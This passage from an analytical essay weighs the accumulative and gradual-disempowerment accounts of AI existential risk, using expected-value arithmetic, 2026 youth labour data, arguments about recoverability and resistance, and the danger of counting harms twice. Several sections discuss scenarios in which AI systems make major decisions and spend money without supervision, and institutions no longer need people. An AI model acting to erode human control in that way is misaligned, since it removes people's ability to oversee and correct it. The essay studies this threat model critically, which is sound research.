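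The result depends heavily on small guesses about how a depression would affect existential risk. At $10 million per life, the hidden cost exceeds the direct cost if the depression raises existential risk by more than about one in 4,800, a change far too small to measure. A depression could also lower the risk, since it might reduce investment in AI and give safety researchers more time. If it lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the same formula would put the benefit at $80 trillion, against a direct cost of $16.7 trillion. Anyone who would hesitate to welcome a depression because of that guess should be just as cautious about a guess that makes the depression look worse.

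### Adding the harms without counting them twice

Suppose that the depression has a 20% chance of happening. The overall probability of an existential catastrophe is then

20% × 1.1% + 80% × 1.0% = 1.02%.

The expected direct cost of the depression is $3.3 trillion. At $80 quadrillion for an existential catastrophe, the risk that exists with or without the depression costs $800 trillion, and the risk that the depression adds costs $16 trillion. The total depends on where an assessor enters that $16 trillion:

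| Where the added risk appears | Depression | Existential risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $3.3 trillion | $800 trillion | $803.3 trillion |
| Under the depression | $19.3 trillion | $800 trillion | $819.3 trillion |
| Under existential risk | $3.3 trillion | $816 trillion | $819.3 trillion |
| Under both | $19.3 trillion | $816 trillion | $835.3 trillion |

The second and third rows both give the correct total. But an official who read only the depression's entry in the third row would think that preventing it was worth $3.3 trillion, when it is worth $19.3 trillion. The mistake in the fourth row could easily occur if one team of experts assessed economic risks, another assessed existential risks, and both included the same chain of events. This mistake was possible in the Delphi study because the top level of severity included existential outcomes for both unemployment and misalignment.

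Sienicki and Sienicki show that expected losses can be added even when the harms influence one another, provided that no loss is counted twice. However, each estimate has to describe the harm as it would occur alongside the others, because an estimate that assumes everything else is normal may be wrong.

This matters a great deal for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, in which the danger comes from harms combining. Suppose mass unemployment and a collapse of trust in public information would each raise existential risk by 0.01 percentage points alone, but by 0.1 points together. If an existential catastrophe is valued at $80 quadrillion, separate assessments would put the added risk at $8 trillion for each harm, or $16 trillion in all, when the true figure is $80 trillion.

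Valuing the prevention of each harm separately gives a different wrong total. If both harms are coming, preventing either one lowers the added risk from 0.1 to 0.01 points, which is worth $72 trillion. Two agencies could each truthfully claim this benefit, for a total of $144 trillion, although preventing both harms is worth only $80 trillion. Once one agency has succeeded, the other's work is worth $8 trillion. Whoever sets the budget therefore has to compare combinations of projects, as in Martin and Pindyck's analysis of joint catastrophes.

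### What the 2026 labour data can test

The economic route starts with AI displacing workers on a large scale. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no evidence of widespread displacement in the payroll records of millions of American workers through June 2026. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. This gap had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

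The 19% is the gap in employment growth between these young people and their less exposed peers, not the share who lost their jobs. If their peers' employment grew by 10%, employment in the exposed group fell by about 11%. If their peers' employment grew by 25%, employment in the exposed group also grew slightly.

AI may not be the only cause. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google responded to the first version of the study by blaming interest rates, although its researchers had tried to control for other economic shocks. Higher rates could hurt young workers in particular if companies respond by hiring fewer people rather than laying off existing staff. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. That timing doesn't show whether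 AI or interest rates were responsible, because central banks in both countries were raising rates in the same year that ChatGPT came out.

Brookings, a think tank, describes research on AI and the labour market as still at an early stage. In several of the best-known studies, researchers grade occupations by how much of their work AI could do or already does, then compare the grades with changes in employment. A different grading method could change which occupations count as more exposed to AI.

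None of these studies measures loss of human control. A graduate who can't find a job as a programmer can still vote, and the company that didn't hire her still has human managers who can change their minds. Even a collapse in employment would confirm only the first step of the economic route. The absence of widespread displacement is also weak evidence against the later steps, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the worst effects only when AI can replace people at nearly everything.

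They suggest that economists estimate AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, or track how many major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Researchers could also measure how much of the most popular cultural material people still create. These figures would measure influence much more closely than a count of jobs does. They still wouldn't show whether the loss of influence was permanent, because people at a company that lets AI choose its suppliers may start making that choice again next month.

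Kasirzadeh proposes a network of agencies that would each watch one part of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. She considers the objection that so many small effects may be impossible to track, and replies that the complexity is real and a simpler model would overlook it. This is a fair defence of studying the problem, but it doesn't show that the agencies would succeed. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Most financial regulators failed to foresee the crisis of 2008, even though they had far better data than anyone has on trust or human influence.

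### Does it matter if society can recover?

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that severe disruption isn't enough to establish existential loss, because a disruption is existential only if humanity can't recover from it. A society that hasn't recovered after 50 years may still recover later, so a long depression doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. Delegating decisions to AI doesn't prove it either, because people constantly delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. They accept that gradual disempowerment could be existential, but only if people had also lost every realistic way to regain their influence.

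A supporter of the accumulative hypothesis can agree with all this. In the worked example, no existential catastrophe follows the depression in 98.9% of cases. The depression is a recoverable harm, but it raises existential risk by making an unrecoverable harm more likely. The objection therefore affects only the number that goes into the formula. Anyone who claims that a depression adds a tenth of a percentage point to that risk should be able to explain what would stop people from rebuilding.

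Kulveit and colleagues explain why the loss could be permanent. Property seizures, lost rights and even genocides have happened before, but the institutions responsible still relied on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI did the work, an institution could survive without meeting anyone's needs. This is the best argument for permanence in the accumulative literature, because it identifies a safeguard that has always existed and that AI could remove.

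This argument rests on a comparison with oil states, which don't all behave alike. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens' work, as long as the institutions are in place first. But Norway still taxes its citizens and employs them as soldiers and police, so its government has never been fully independent of their work.

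### People who fight back

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens riot only when the power fails, and in the gradual disempowerment account most people simply adapt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He argues that both accounts include only feedback that worsens the danger and omit feedback that would limit it. People have often organised against technology that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to get rules on the use of AI.

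The criticism applies more to Kasirzadeh's scenario than to her general theory. Her diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she lists the point at which stabilising feedback stops working as an open question. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, but expect AI-powered surveillance and security forces to suppress it.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He thinks today's displaced workers may do better because many are highly skilled and well placed to organise. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters had leverage because studios couldn't yet make films without them, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which that is no longer true. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still modest and fewer people see a reason to resist.

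He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese state keeps tighter control of companies. If people stayed in charge in some countries, humanity as a whole might still recover. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that rely on people could fall behind economically and militarily, which would push them to follow the rest. No one knows how strong that pressure would be. Countries have kept very different welfare systems through decades of global competition, but none has had to compete with an economy that needs no workers.

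Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI facing a movement of those it has displaced. He argues that the expectation of powerful AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Such a conflict might slow the spread of AI and lower one existential risk, but also make war more likely and raise another. The added risk in the worked example would then be a sum of increases and decreases, and it would be hard to guess even whether the total was positive or negative.

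### Does every harm become existential?

A long enough story can link almost any harm to a collapse. For example, a biased hiring program makes some applicants distrust employers, distrust weakens democracy, and a weak democracy handles the next crisis badly. If such a story is enough to make the program an existential risk, the term no longer helps anyone set priorities.

Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and that her scenario includes only those that could do significant damage to whole systems. This excludes many harms in principle, but without a threshold an assessor can't determine which ones.

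A stricter test is to estimate how much the hiring program raises the probability of extinction. At $10 million per life, an increase of one in a trillion adds $80,000 to the program's cost. This is trivial compared with the harm to thousands of rejected applicants, and nobody would need to call the program existential. An increase of one in a million adds $80 billion, and the harm to the applicants becomes the smaller part of the total. No evidence could distinguish between the two probabilities, so the test can expose an exaggerated claim only when someone states a number and defends each step behind it.

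Counting future people makes the problem worse. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, even a one-in-a-trillion increase in existential risk means an expected loss of 10,000 lives, far more than the program's direct harm. The hidden part would then make up most of the expected loss from practically every ordinary harm, and the ranking of harms would depend almost entirely on numbers nobody can estimate. If only people now alive count, the direct harm still decides most comparisons, and the accumulative hypothesis makes a practical difference mainly for disruptions on the scale of a depression or a breakdown of government.
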